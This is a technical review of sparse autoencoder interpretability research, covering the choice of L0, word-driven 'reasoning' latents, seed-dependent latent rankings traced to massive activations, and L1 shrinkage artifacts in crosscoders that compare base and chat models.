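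The best L0 can also differ between latents in the same SAE. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso raised the L0 to 750 in layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, most projections moved closer to zero, a sign of less mixing, but a second group of very large projections appeared. They suspect that 750 was too high for some latents and still too low for others. JumpReLU SAEs, which have a separate threshold for each latent, did better than BatchTopK SAEs at high L0. In the toy model, JumpReLU SAEs also reached almost the correct L0 on their own across a wide range of penalty weights.

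The best-scoring L0 also depends on the test. In the Gemma Scope SAEs, first-letter latents were cleanest at an L0 of about 25 to 50 in the earlier layers and 50 to 100 in the later ones, well below 200. The SAEs differed in width and training method, and Chanin and colleagues warned against treating these values as optimal because results varied by letter. Still, a researcher studying spelling would choose a different dictionary for the same model than one using the probing benchmark.

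There may be no single correct set of features to count. "Lion", "animal" and "noun" can all accurately describe what a model represents at one token, and many features vary in strength, so the number present depends on how finely one divides them and how strong a feature must be to count. Zhang and colleagues consider it an open question whether a uniquely correct dictionary exists, and cite work in which separately trained SAEs decomposed the same activations inconsistently.

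The case against very low values of L0 holds whatever the answer is. When the model represents more features at once than the SAE can use, training favors latents that mix features, and better reconstruction will not reveal them. A researcher who finds an interesting latent at the top of a list can repeat the analysis with SAEs at several higher values of L0. If the latent loses its place or its top words change, the ranking depended on the limit. If neither changes, that is some evidence for the latent. But absorption can persist across all of these SAEs, so the researcher also needs to test the latent on labelled examples it should detect.

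## Latents ranked as reasoning features that respond to particular words

A researcher can test a "starts with S" latent by listing words that start with S and checking which ones activate it, but there is no such list for reasoning. Researchers have therefore often used contrastive selection, ranking latents by how much more active they are on texts with reasoning than on texts without it, and labelled the top ones "reasoning features". A latent that responds only to words like "wait", "so" and "let" can also rank near the top, because the chain of thought a model writes when it works through a problem is full of them.

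### How the latents reach the top

In *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) chose ten words typical of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 and scored each SAE latent by how much of its activation fell within a few tokens of those words. They had trained the SAE, which had 65,536 latents and an L1 penalty, on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a smaller model that imitates R1. They examined the top 200 latents by hand and kept 46, which they believe are responsible for the model's reasoning.

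Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, tested the more general method of comparing two collections of text. They used 1,000 passages of reasoning and 1,000 of ordinary text, mostly from the web, each 64 tokens long. For each latent they recorded the highest activation in every passage and computed

Cohen's d = (mean on reasoning − mean on ordinary text) / pooled standard deviation

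They then tested the 100 latents with the highest d. Because the score uses only the highest activation in a passage, a single word can determine a passage's value. Suppose a latent has an activation of 1 on "wait" and 0 on everything else, and "wait" occurs in 50% of the reasoning passages and 5% of the others. Its d is about 1.17. The average d of the top 100 latents in the main experiments was between 0.68 and 1.04, so this latent would rank high even though it responds only to one word.

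The ranking also depended heavily on the choice of reasoning texts. Ma and colleagues used two collections, one of difficult maths problems and one of general questions. A latent that represents reasoning in general should rank in the top 100 for both, but for the Gemma 3 models, the top-100 lists from the two collections shared only 11 to 32 latents.

### Inserting words into ordinary text

For each latent, Ma and colleagues found the words and short phrases that activated it most strongly in the reasoning texts. They inserted a few of these into ordinary passages, typically three tokens per passage, and measured how much the latent's activation rose. They tried eight ways of inserting them, such as putting them at the start or scattering them through the text, and used the result with the largest effect. They classified a latent as word-driven if the rise was statistically significant and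 had an effect size (d) of at least 0.2.

| Model and layers | Word-driven, maths | Word-driven, general questions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B (17, 22, 27) | 45–79% | 56–83% |
| Gemma-3-4B (17, 22, 27) | 89–90% | 72–79% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B (19) | 77% | 59% |
| Llama-3.1-8B (16) | 83% | 67% |
| Gemma-2-9B (21) | 46% | 43% |
| Gemma-2-2B (13) | 56% | 43% |

These figures come from the revised paper. The first version, from January 2026, gave a range of 59% to 94%. Across the first three models in the table, 44% of the latents showed a large effect (d of 0.8 or more), 12% a medium one and 18% a small one. In Gemma-2-2B, at most 2% showed a large effect. The choice of ranking score mattered less. On one layer of Gemma-3-4B, 95% and 96% of the latents selected by two other scores were word-driven, compared with 90% of those selected by Cohen's d.

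Taking the best of eight attempts could inflate the results, but only slightly, because with 500 passages in each condition, chance alone would rarely produce a d of 0.2. A bigger problem is that "word-driven" covers any latent that the words activate noticeably, even if it also responds to something else. In layer 22 of Gemma-3-12B, the inserted words raised average activation from 417 to 550, close to the 558 on real reasoning, but they raised the median only from 26 to 69, compared with 144 on real reasoning. The words therefore explain the strongest activations well but the typical ones only in part.

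### Searching for counterexamples

Ma and colleagues then tested latents that the inserted words had not activated, up to 20 per configuration. Another language model, Gemini 3 Pro, examined the examples that activated each latent most strongly, guessed what the latent responded to, and wrote two kinds of counterexample. The first was text without reasoning that should activate the latent, and it succeeded if the activation exceeded half of the latent's maximum on reasoning text. The second was a paraphrase of a reasoning passage that should leave the latent inactive, and it succeeded if the activation stayed below 5% of that maximum. The search ended after three successes of each kind or ten rounds.

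None of the 248 latents in the main experiments or the 117 from the other three models passed as a genuine reasoning feature. One latent in Gemma-3-4B was active when the model planned how to subtract 4 stickers from 7. It was also active on a first-person account of stocking a break room with coffee that used words like "first", "effectively" and "thoroughly". When Gemini rewrote the sticker problem to remove the first-person planning but keep the subtraction, the latent was inactive.

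Some of the paraphrases are less convincing. One turned a passage about how to answer a question on AI trends into a plain statement that generative AI is advancing rapidly. This removed the planning along with its vocabulary, so a latent for planning should be inactive. The standard is also strict, because ten rounds allow 50 attempts of each kind and three successes are enough to reject a latent. Even a latent that was right 90% of the time would probably fail. Most latents did much worse than that. Of the 153 for which Ma and colleagues report the number of rounds, 75% failed within two, so at least three of at most ten attempts of each kind had succeeded.

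Ma and colleagues also tried steering, which means adding a latent's direction to the model's activations as it generates text. Gemma-3-12B scored 26.7% on a set of competition maths problems without steering, and 20.0%, 10.0% and 26.7% when steered with each of the top three latents in turn. On multiple-choice science questions, its accuracy fell from 37.9% to 13.6%, 20.2% and 33.3%. The first two of these steered scores are below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so those latents probably disrupted the model's output in general. The experiment is therefore poor evidence about reasoning, and Ma and colleagues treat it as supplementary.

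### A theorem on cue words and spread-out signals

Ma and colleagues also prove a theorem about why a sparsity penalty might favour cue words. They assume that an activation has two parts. A cue, such as the word "wait", always contributes the same strength a along one direction. The rest of the reasoning contributes a vector of typical length b, which varies from input to input and is spread evenly over m other directions. The argument then has four steps:

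1. The dictionary has one latent for each direction, all at right angles, so the L1 problem splits into a separate problem for each latent.
2. Each strength undergoes soft thresholding with a threshold of t = λ/2.
3. The cue is a single strength, so a − t of it survives.
4. The other part consists of m strengths with a typical size of b/√m. The larger m is, the smaller each one becomes, although their combined length stays the same. Once b/√m is well below t, almost all of them become zero.

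The table shows the effect of a 0.3 threshold on signals that each have a total length of 1. In the last two rows, the strengths are random, as in the theorem.

| Signal | Squared length before | Squared length after |
|---|---|---|
| One direction, strength 1 | 1 | 0.49 |
| 25 directions, 0.2 each | 1 | 0 |
| 25 directions, random, typically 0.2 | 1 | 0.05 |
| 100 directions, random, typically 0.1 | 1 | 0.0004 |

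With u = t√m/b, the theorem states that the average squared length that survives from the spread-out part is at most

b² × √(2/π) × e^(−u²/2) / u

A second theorem covers TopK. If the signal is spread over 1,000 directions and the SAE keeps ten latents, it captures at most 17% of the squared length on average.

The result depends on the spread-out part varying between inputs. If all 25 strengths were 0.2 on every input, they would form a single fixed direction of length 1, and training could give that direction its own latent. The theorem doesn't account for this because it takes the dictionary as given. It also assumes, without evidence from a real model, that reasoning looks like random variation over many directions. If reasoning has recurring parts, such as a fixed direction for "this step contradicts an earlier one", an SAE could represent them with as small a sparsity penalty as a cue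 word.

The dictionaries in the experiments don't meet the assumptions either. The SAE for the DeepSeek model has an L1 penalty, but its 65,536 latents share a space of 4,096 dimensions, so they can't all be at right angles. The Gemma 3 SAEs come from a public collection described in *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy et al., 2025). These use JumpReLU and penalise the number of active latents, so they have no L1 shrinkage, though their thresholds can still remove weak, spread-out signals. On the maths texts, 77% of the latents from the L1-trained SAE were word-driven, compared with about 90% for Gemma-3-4B. The models differ in too many ways for this comparison to be conclusive, but it doesn't suggest that L1 in particular makes latents word-driven. Training several SAEs on one model, each with a different penalty, would be a better test.

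### Complete and incomplete solutions

Comparing good reasoning with bad reasoning should avoid some of these problems, because both sets contain reasoning words. Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*. They selected 1,000 high-reward and 1,000 low-reward answers that a model had written during reinforcement learning. They then trained a JumpReLU SAE with 16,384 latents on Llama-3.1-8B's activations for these texts.

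They measured separation with the silhouette score, which is near 0 when two groups overlap and near 1 when they are far apart. The score was 0.005 over all latents, and 0.79 after they kept only the latents that individually separated the groups and projected them with UMAP, a visualisation method. Some improvement was guaranteed, because they picked latents that separated the groups and then measured separation on the same texts.

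Nagilla and colleagues looked for simpler differences between the two sets that the selected latents might be responding to. A boxed final answer appeared in 99% of the high-reward answers and 69% of the low-reward ones. All of the high-reward answers had a finished reasoning section, compared with 83% of the low-reward ones, and the median lengths were 1,211 and 453 words. The team then trained classifiers without access to the model's activations and measured their AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen high-reward answer scores higher than a randomly chosen low-reward one (0.5 is chance). A classifier that used only length and whether the answer had a finished reasoning section and a boxed final answer reached 0.70. One that used the words of the text reached 0.84 in the same test.

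They conclude that the separation mostly reflects whether a solution is complete. The evidence is suggestive but doesn't fully support "mostly". The 0.70 figure has an uncertainty of ±0.20, and the word classifier still reached 0.83 after the team removed digits and answer-related words, so the vocabulary must also reflect some other difference, possibly in topic, problem difficulty or quality of reasoning. About 690 of the low-reward responses did include a boxed answer, so comparing only responses with boxed answers and similar lengths would have been a more direct test.

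As another control, Nagilla and colleagues ran the same analysis with an SAE trained on ordinary text. No single latent separated the groups well enough to pass the threshold, and even the 50 most different ones gave a silhouette score of only 0.02. So the clear clusters appeared only with the SAE trained on these 2,000 answers. Two latents remained with fairly readable top words, one for mathematical symbols and one for words like "think", "formula" and "must". The researchers do not claim that either latent causes reasoning.

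### Whether a word-triggered latent can still take part in reasoning

A defender of these latents can accept all of this and reply that models reason in words, so a latent that responds to "wait" might help start the rethinking that follows. Ma and colleagues' conclusion concerns only latents that represent reasoning alone. They don't rule out latents that mix a cue with part of the reasoning, or reasoning spread over many latents.

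Some evidence suggests that the cue words matter, but it is only correlational. *Oops, Wait* (2026) finds that "wait" often appears near the point where a model's probability for its answer jumps. The word tends to introduce a new idea before the jump and a check after it.

The steering results are mixed. When Galichin and colleagues amplified their best latent, accuracy on 30 competition problems rose from 53.3% to 66.7%, a difference of four problems. They had shortlisted latents by their effect on another maths benchmark. In *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns*, Troitskii, Pal and colleagues (2025) ranked latents by their estimated effect on the probability of "wait". Amplifying some of the top ones only made the model repeat the word, while other latents made it start over or express doubt. On 100 maths problems with a baseline accuracy of about 81%, amplifying four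 latents one at a time gave accuracies of 84%, 81%, 79% and 61%. The solutions got longer each time, even when accuracy did not improve.

Fang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, compared steering with latents to making the related words more likely. On competition maths, steering produced the intended strategy, such as backtracking, in 76% of cases, as judged by other language models, and boosting the words did so in 41%. The latents may still only promote words, because the SAE was on the model's last layer, where steering can affect only the choice of the next word. They probably worked better because they shifted the whole vocabulary instead of a short list of words. Fang and colleagues also found that a latent's activation was a poor guide to its effect. In two models, 33% and 27% of the latents selected by Galichin's activation-based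 score could control a strategy, compared with 61% and 52% of those selected by their effect on keywords.

A more decisive test would leave "wait" in the text, ablate the latent at that point and let the model continue. The model should correct its mistakes as often as before if the latent only responds to the word, but if the latent takes part in the reasoning, corrections and accuracy should fall by more than after ablating other latents. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) uses a suitable control. It ablates latents that are active both when a model answers directly and when it reasons first, and compares them with randomly chosen latents whose removal changes the activation by the same amount. Ablating the shared latents had a large effect on the answer's probability, while ablating the random ones had almost none.

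Ablating one latent at a time could still miss a real contribution if several latents respond to the same word. In *How Does Chain of Thought Think?*, Chen, Plaat and van Stein copied latent activations from runs with worked examples in the prompt into runs without those examples. In the larger of their two models, this raised the probability of the right answer, but the useful information was spread well beyond the latents that differed most between the runs. The test should therefore also ablate groups of latents that respond to "wait", with random groups of the same size as a control.

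## Importance rankings of latents that change between training runs

The experiments on "wait" latents each used a single trained SAE. Training starts from random weights, so another random seed can produce a different dictionary. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same activations in the same order and changed only the seed. They paired the latents of two SAEs one to one and counted a pair as shared if both the encoder and the decoder directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Two SAEs with 131,000 latents for Llama 3 8B shared 30% of them. Two smaller SAEs for Pythia-160M shared 42%, and with nine, about 35% of the latents in each had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Some of those latents had excellent descriptions, such as a latent for abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations.

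The latents at the top of an importance ranking might change less between training runs than the rest. If removing a latent does a lot of damage to the model's predictions, the model and the data should largely determine its direction, so retraining should find it again. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) found some support for this in 96 TopK SAEs for GPT-2. About 52% of the latents recurred in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% recurred in at most 5%. Removing random samples of the rarely recurring latents did much less damage than removing samples of the stable ones, even when four times as many of the rarely recurring latents were removed.

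### Recurrence at the top of the list

Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found the opposite among the most important latents. They trained TopK SAEs with 64 active latents per token on the middle layers of ten language models, usually with five seeds each. To measure a latent's importance, they set it to zero in the SAE's reconstruction and recorded the rise in the model's next-token cross-entropy loss. They counted a latent as recurring if its decoder direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with that of a latent from another run.

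| Share of latents that recur | GPT-2 | Pythia-1.4B | Qwen-2.5-7B | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10 | 10% | 20% | 10% | 100% |
| Top 50 | 5.5% | 6% | 6% | 87% |
| Top 150 | 46% | 53% | 39% | 83% |
| Top 300 | 60% | 69% | 62% | 81% |
| Whole dictionary | 47% | 63% | 48% | 58% |

In GPT-2, about 47 of the top 50 latents by importance had no counterpart in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 latents chosen at random. The problem affects only the very top of the list. The top 300 recurred more often than average, and importance correlated weakly and positively with recurrence over the whole dictionary in every model. But researchers usually look at the top few dozen latents.

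### Massive activations

Delisle and Tan trace the problem to the extremely large activations in language models that Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) described in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*. In LLaMA2-7B, at most four of the roughly 40,000 values in a layer's output for a short text were huge. The largest was about 2,000, while the median was 0.2. These huge values always occurred in the same two coordinates, and only at the first token and the first full stop or line break.

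These values hardly depend on the text, but the model needs them. Setting the four values to zero cut average accuracy on five benchmarks from 69% to 37%, whereas setting them to their usual averages changed nothing. They act as a constant that attracts attention, so in later layers most attention goes to the tokens that carry them. This is known as an attention sink.

*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) attributes massive activations to a few early feed-forward blocks, the parts of a layer that process each token separately. When a token's activation lines up with a trigger direction, the block amplifies it quadratically. Each layer adds its output to a running total, so the large values persist through the middle of the network. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) narrows the trigger to a single coordinate of the block's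 input.

A few such tokens can account for most of the variance in a dataset. Suppose 1% of tokens have a value of 3,000 along one direction and all others have 0. The variance along that direction is 0.01 × 0.99 × 3,000², or about 89,000. If the variance in all other directions adds up to 4,000, this one direction accounts for 96% of the total. The direction with the most variance is the first principal component, or PC1. In the models that Delisle and Tan studied, PC1 accounted for 70% to 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers.

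### Many ways to reconstruct one direction

An SAE can reconstruct a signal of strength s along PC1 with a single latent that points in exactly that direction and has an activation of s. It can also use two latents, each at 60 degrees to PC1 and on opposite sides of it. Write v for PC1 and u for some direction at right angles to it. The two latents then have the directions

0.5v + 0.87u and 0.5v − 0.87u

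If both latents have activation s, their parts along v add up to s and their parts perpendicular to v cancel. The reconstruction is perfect, but the total activation is 2s instead of s.

Any other direction perpendicular to PC1 could replace u, so there are infinitely many such pairs. If another run uses a direction perpendicular to both v and u, its latents have a cosine similarity of 0.25 with those of the first run, far below 0.7. TopK limits how many latents are active but not how strongly, so for this signal alone it does not favor one solution over another.

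Real SAEs use many more than two latents for this. On tokens with massive activations, about 63 of the 64 active latents in GPT-2 were at least slightly aligned with PC1. Delisle and Tan call the partly aligned latents tiles. Each model had 38 to 106 tiles, about 1% of the dictionary. At most 2.6% of a model's tiles recurred. In the five dictionaries with a latent that pointed almost exactly along PC1, that latent recurred in every run.

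Ablation ranks the tiles highest because removing one latent of a pair breaks the cancellation. The reconstruction then loses half of the signal along PC1 and gains a sideways error of about 0.87s. The effect is larger at steeper angles. Two latents at 80 degrees to PC1 each need an activation of 2.9s, so removing one leaves an error of length 2.9s, while removing both leaves an error of only s. Single ablations therefore overstate the importance of cancelling units, although they understate the importance of redundant ones.

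To test this explanation, Delisle and Tan removed only the part of each top-50 latent perpendicular to PC1, leaving the reconstruction along PC1 intact. This reproduced 88% to 100% of the damage from removing the whole latents in four affected models. The result is weaker evidence than it seems, because ordinary latents are also almost entirely perpendicular to PC1, and the same calculation gave about 106% in the Gemma models.

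Their direct measure of cancellation is more convincing. For a group of latents more aligned with PC1 than most, they added up the squared lengths of the latents' sideways parts, then divided by the squared length of the sum of those parts. A ratio near 1 means no cancellation. The ratio was 457 in Qwen-2.5-7B and 1.9 in Gemma-2-9B, compared with 0.89 to 0.99 for random groups.

The attributions correctly describe what happens when the language model runs on that SAE's reconstruction. But the sideways parts are absent from the original activation, so the ranking mostly reflects how one SAE happened to split up a signal. Retraining exposes this mistake, which it does not do for the lasso's irrelevant variable.

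This also helps reconcile the result with that of Gerasimov and colleagues. They sampled at random from about 1,600 latents that rarely recurred, so a few dozen extreme ones could easily have had little effect on the average. Their comparable SAEs also explained only 89% of the variance, compared with 99.6% in Delisle and Tan's GPT-2 experiments, which suggests that PC1 was far less dominant in Gerasimov and colleagues' data.

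### Adding a small L1 penalty

With a penalty on total activation, the reconstructions no longer have equal loss. The penalty is 2λs for the pair at 60 degrees and λs for the single aligned latent. More generally, the total activation is never less than the length of the signal, and equals it only if every active latent points exactly along the signal. To test whether favoring aligned latents would make the top latents more reproducible, Delisle and Tan added an L1 penalty to TopK SAEs for GPT-2.

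| Weight of L1 penalty | Top 50 that recur | Active latents | Unexplained variance outside PC1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.4% | 64.0 | 13.9% |
| 0.03 | 14.8% | 64.0 | 13.9% |
| 0.1 | 52.1% | 63.8 | 13.9% |
| 0.3 | 94.9% | 63.5 | 13.9% |

Reproducibility improved with almost no loss in sparsity or reconstruction. However, the SAEs kept using partly aligned latents instead of the single aligned latent that the two-latent example would suggest. The number of partly aligned latents rose from 65 to about 1,300, and they still made up 73% of the top 50, but different runs now found similar ones. The penalty may have given one arrangement a lower loss than its alternatives without making it simple, so high recurrence alone doesn't show that the cancellation has disappeared.

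The right weight also depends on the training setup. In another GPT-2 experiment, a weight of 0.3 left almost no active latents. For Pythia-1.4B, recurrence reached 94% at a weight of 0.1. But at a weight of 10, only about eight latents per token remained active, and the error outside PC1 more than doubled.

Delisle and Tan then compared five ways of training an SAE. The table gives the percentage of the top 50 latents that recurred.

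| Model | PC1's share of variance | TopK | BatchTopK | JumpReLU | Gated | ReLU with L1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 6 | 33 | 32 | 47 | 97 |
| GPT-2 | 97.0% | 5.5 | 17.5 | 11.5 | 11 | 100 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.9% | 56 | 62 | 61 | 99 | 97 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96.4% | 10 | 14 | 12 | 86 | 98.5 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 95.7% | 10 | 18 | 26 | 15 | 97 |
| Pythia-160M | 93.4% | 9 | 9.5 | 14.5 | 87 | 96.5 |
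| Gemma-2-2B | 78.1% | 80.5 | 72.5 | 76 | 79 | 97 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 70.0% | 90 | 90 | 75 | 63 | 95 |

Only the standard design with an L1 penalty was reliable across all eight models. The Gated SAE avoids shrinkage by not penalising the strength of its latents, which seems to have brought back the ambiguity. When Delisle and Tan added a penalty with a weight of 0.3 on the activations of Gated SAEs for GPT-2, recurrence among the top 50 rose from 11% to 98%. With a weight of 0.1, recurrence reached 89% when the penalty affected only the parameters that set the strength, but stayed at 10% when it affected only the encoder weights shared by both parts. The Gated results are also sensitive to tuning. For Pythia-6.9B, raising the original penalty weight from 7 to 8 increased recurrence from 15% to 77%.

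Using L1 alone worsens reconstruction. In the comparison by Gerasimov and colleagues, an L1-trained SAE with about 62 active latents had almost no unstable latents but explained 83% of the variance, against 89% for TopK with 64. Among TopK SAEs, raising the limit from 32 to 80 active latents more than doubled the share of unstable latents, from 5% to 12%. Paulo and Belrose also found less overlap between runs at higher limits. Stability is a poor guide to the right L0, because several runs with too low a limit could all learn the same mixed latents.

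### Inflated reconstruction scores

PC1 also distorts the usual measure of reconstruction quality. If w is PC1's share of the variance, then

total unexplained share = w × (unexplained share along PC1) + (1 − w) × (unexplained share outside PC1)

SAEs reconstruct PC1 almost perfectly, so the first term is close to zero and the total is roughly (1 − w) times the error outside PC1. For Qwen-2.5-7B, 1 − w is only 0.0011. The SAE explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside PC1, which contains most of the information about the text.

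| Model | PC1's share of variance | Unexplained in total | Unexplained outside PC1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.89% | 0.04% | 33.0% |
| GPT-2 | 96.85% | 0.44% | 14.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.74% | 0.83% | 25.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.29% | 6.67% | 21.7% |

By total variance, the SAE for Qwen looks about 180 times better than the one for Gemma-2-9B, but it is clearly worse outside PC1. Total variance still works for comparing SAEs on the same activations, because w is the same for all of them. It is misleading for comparing SAEs across models or layers, or for measuring how much an SAE misses in absolute terms.

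Many public dictionaries avoid most of this problem. In Gemma Scope, Llama Scope and OpenAI's SAEs for GPT-2, the median error outside PC1 was only 1.02 to 1.05 times the total error. OpenAI's SAEs first rescale every activation to the same length, which removes the effect of a few tokens with huge activations. For Gemma Scope 2, which Ma and colleagues used for the Gemma 3 models, the median ratio was 2.1.

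### Repairs

Delisle and Tan's most thorough proposed repair is to bypass PC1. They subtract each activation's component along PC1, train the SAE on the remainder, and add the component back before the language model continues. Recurrence among the top 50 rose from 5.5% to 73% in GPT-2 and from 6% to 99.5% in Qwen-2.5-7B. The error outside PC1 fell by 34% in Qwen and by 1% to 5% in the other models, partly because the SAE no longer uses nearly all its active latents for PC1 when it reconstructs a massive activation.

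For an existing SAE, they leave out of the ranking any latent whose squared cosine similarity with PC1 is 0.01 or more. This excludes at most 4% of the active dictionary. Of the new top 50 latents, 77.5% to 96% recurred across runs. The rule uses no information from other runs, so it doesn't select for recurrence directly. In GPT-2, the average damage from removing a top-50 latent fell from 0.097 to 0.013, which gives an idea of how much the old ranking depended on tiles.

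Massive activations in GPT-2 occur almost only at the first token, and leaving that token out of the importance calculation raised recurrence from 5.5% to 70% without any retraining. This won't work for Qwen-2.5-7B, where PC1 still accounts for 99.7% of the variance at positions after the first token.

One can also replace a latent's activation with other positive values it takes, instead of with zero. In GPT-2, 83% of the top 50 latents then recurred across training runs without a bypass, presumably because a tile's activation varies little between massive tokens, so a typical value preserves most of the cancellation. In Pythia-1.4B, only 27.5% recurred without a bypass, compared with 95.5% when the SAE also bypassed PC1.

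PC1 still matters to the model after it is removed from the ranking. Replacing the component with its overall average raised GPT-2's loss from 3.93 to 4.73 and Qwen's from 2.58 to 8.44. In GPT-2, replacing it with the average for each token position kept the loss at 3.93, so the model depends on the signal but uses hardly any information in it about the particular text. A complete ranking should list PC1 as a separate item, much as Arora and colleagues do with reconstruction error.

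### Whether the new rankings are more useful

Reproducible latents are not necessarily useful, so Delisle and Tan also tested them by steering. They used sentences in which the subject determines whether the next word should be "is" or "are". They chose five latents from each top 50 and replaced their activations with those from a version of the sentence with the subject changed from singular to plural or the reverse. They counted the edit as a success if it switched which verb the model gave the higher probability and a control edit did not. The control used activations from a sentence in which only a noun other than the subject had changed.

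With the original rankings, the success rate was 0% in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen-2.5-7B, the same as for random latents. Excluding latents aligned with PC1 raised it to 9%, 32% and 4%, respectively, and bypassing PC1 raised it to 7%, 38% and 2%. With every ranking, the rate was about 65% in Gemma-2-2B and zero in Pythia-160M. On a second task, which required the model to name the person who receives something, only GPT-2 improved noticeably, from 0.4% to 12%. The corrected rankings are therefore better for steering in some models, but a high rank is still weak evidence of what a latent can control.

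Automated descriptions gave similar results. In Pythia-1.4B, descriptions of the original top 100 latents predicted the latents' activity barely better than chance, with an AUC of 0.55, while descriptions of the top latents after the bypass reached 0.73. In Llama-3.1-8B, however, the AUC fell from 0.84 to 0.74 after the bypass.

The problem depends on a dominant PC1. Without any repair, 87% and 92% of the top 50 latents recurred in the two Gemma models, which had the least dominant PC1. Recurrence was also 96% without repair in the last layer of Pythia-1.4B, where PC1 accounts for only 11% of the variance.

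### Instability in the rest of the dictionary

Bypassing PC1 also leaves most of the disagreement that Paulo and Belrose found. With the bypass, only 44% to 68% of latents in the whole dictionary recurred between training runs, about the same as without it.

Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that the cause is often similar but involves more than one direction. If several features lie in the same plane, an SAE can describe that plane with many different sets of latents. They demonstrated this with 100 artificial features in 32 dimensions, with 20 of the features in a single plane. Separately trained SAEs recovered the other 80 almost perfectly, but a latent for one of the 20 reappeared in only about a quarter of the other runs.

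In GPT-2, they found that the unstable latents of one run occupied much the same region of the activation space as those of another. That region had an effective dimension of about 60% of the full space, compared with 80% for stable latents. Regions this large overlap even by chance, so the agreement is weaker than it might seem. When Delisle and Tan compared regions for their latents aligned with PC1, the score was 0.68 in GPT-2, where chance would give 0.59, but 0.36 in Qwen-2.5-7B, where chance would give 0.04. Gerasimov and colleagues don't claim that every unstable latent arises in this way.

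More training data reduces the share of unstable latents only up to a point. In their GPT-2 experiments, this share fell early in training and then levelled off at about 8%, even with 10 billion tokens. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on small amounts of data with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. The table gives the share of latents in Gemma-2-2B that matched the reference under Paulo and Belrose's strict rule.

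| Training tokens | BatchTopK | ReLU with L1 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2.2% | 28.4% |
| 25 million | 16.9% | 41.1% |
| 50 million | 28.9% | 47.3% |

Reconstruction was already close to the reference at 5 million tokens, so a good reconstruction score is weak evidence that individual latents would reappear in another run. Massive activations are an unlikely explanation, because the team removed the start-of-text token and filtered out extremely large activations. Delisle and Tan trained on only 5 million tokens, though for many passes, so more data might have raised their whole-dictionary figures. The overlap in the table may also be higher than it would be for independent runs. Two of the three matched pairs that Ghosh and colleagues print have the same index in both SAEs, which suggests that the runs started from the same initial weights.

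Penalising the SAE's weights instead of its activations can also increase agreement. In *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) added a small penalty on the squared weights of TopK SAEs for Pythia-70M. The share of live latents that recurred under the strict rule rose from below 2% to about 35%, but roughly 90% of the dictionary's latents died. They suspect that much of the benefit comes from the smaller dictionary, and that an unpenalised SAE with about 1,500 latents would learn similar latents.

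They also report that steering success rose from 6.3% to 13.0%, but the second figure leaves out 115 of the 300 sampled latents, for which the automated method produced no valid description. If those count as failures, the success rate is 8%.

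## Crosscoders and latents ranked as unique to a chat model

*Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024), from the AI company Anthropic, introduced the crosscoder. One of the method's main uses is to compare a base model, which has only learned to predict text, with the chat model that developers make by training it further on conversations. Training a separate SAE on each model is a poor way to find out what chat training changed, because SAEs can differ from one training run to the next. A crosscoder avoids this problem by learning a single dictionary for both models.

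### One activation and two directions

Both models process the same text. The crosscoder's encoder combines their activations at one layer and computes a single activation f for each latent. Each latent has two decoder directions, d_base and d_chat, and the crosscoder reconstructs each model's activation with that model's own directions. The original version has an L1 penalty:

loss = error in base model + error in chat model + λ × sum over latents of f × (‖d_base‖ + ‖d_chat‖)

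Unlike in an ordinary SAE, the lengths of these directions can vary, and they show how much each model uses a latent. If the base model has no use for a latent, the length of d_base should fall to zero. The relative norm difference turns this into a score:

score = ½ × [1 + (‖d_chat‖ − ‖d_base‖) / (the larger of the two lengths)]

A score of 0 means only the base model uses the latent, 0.5 means both models use it equally, and 1 means only the chat model uses it. Sorting by this score puts the latents that seem unique to the chat model at the top.

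Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with a million latents on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. The scores formed three clearly separate groups, with between four and five thousand latents specific to each model. Most of these model-specific latents were hard to interpret.

### Complete shrinkage

*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) describes two ways the L1 penalty can give a shared concept a score of 1. In one, called complete shrinkage, the penalty reduces the base direction to zero even though the base model represents the concept.

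Suppose a concept has a size of 1.0 in the chat model and 0.3 in the base model, so its true score is ½ × (1 + 0.7) = 0.85. Fix the latent's activation at 1 and set λ to 0.8. The crosscoder then chooses each length b separately to minimise

(size − b)² + 0.8b

The slope is zero at b = size − 0.4, which gives a length of 0.6 for the chat model. For the base model it would give −0.1, but a length can't be negative, so the best length is 0. The score therefore rises from 0.85 to 1, and the concept is ranked as unique to the chat model even though both models share it.

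The table repeats the calculation for other sizes in the base model, with the size in the chat model still at 1.0.

| Size in base model | True score | Score under the L1 penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.92 |
| 0.3 | 0.85 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |

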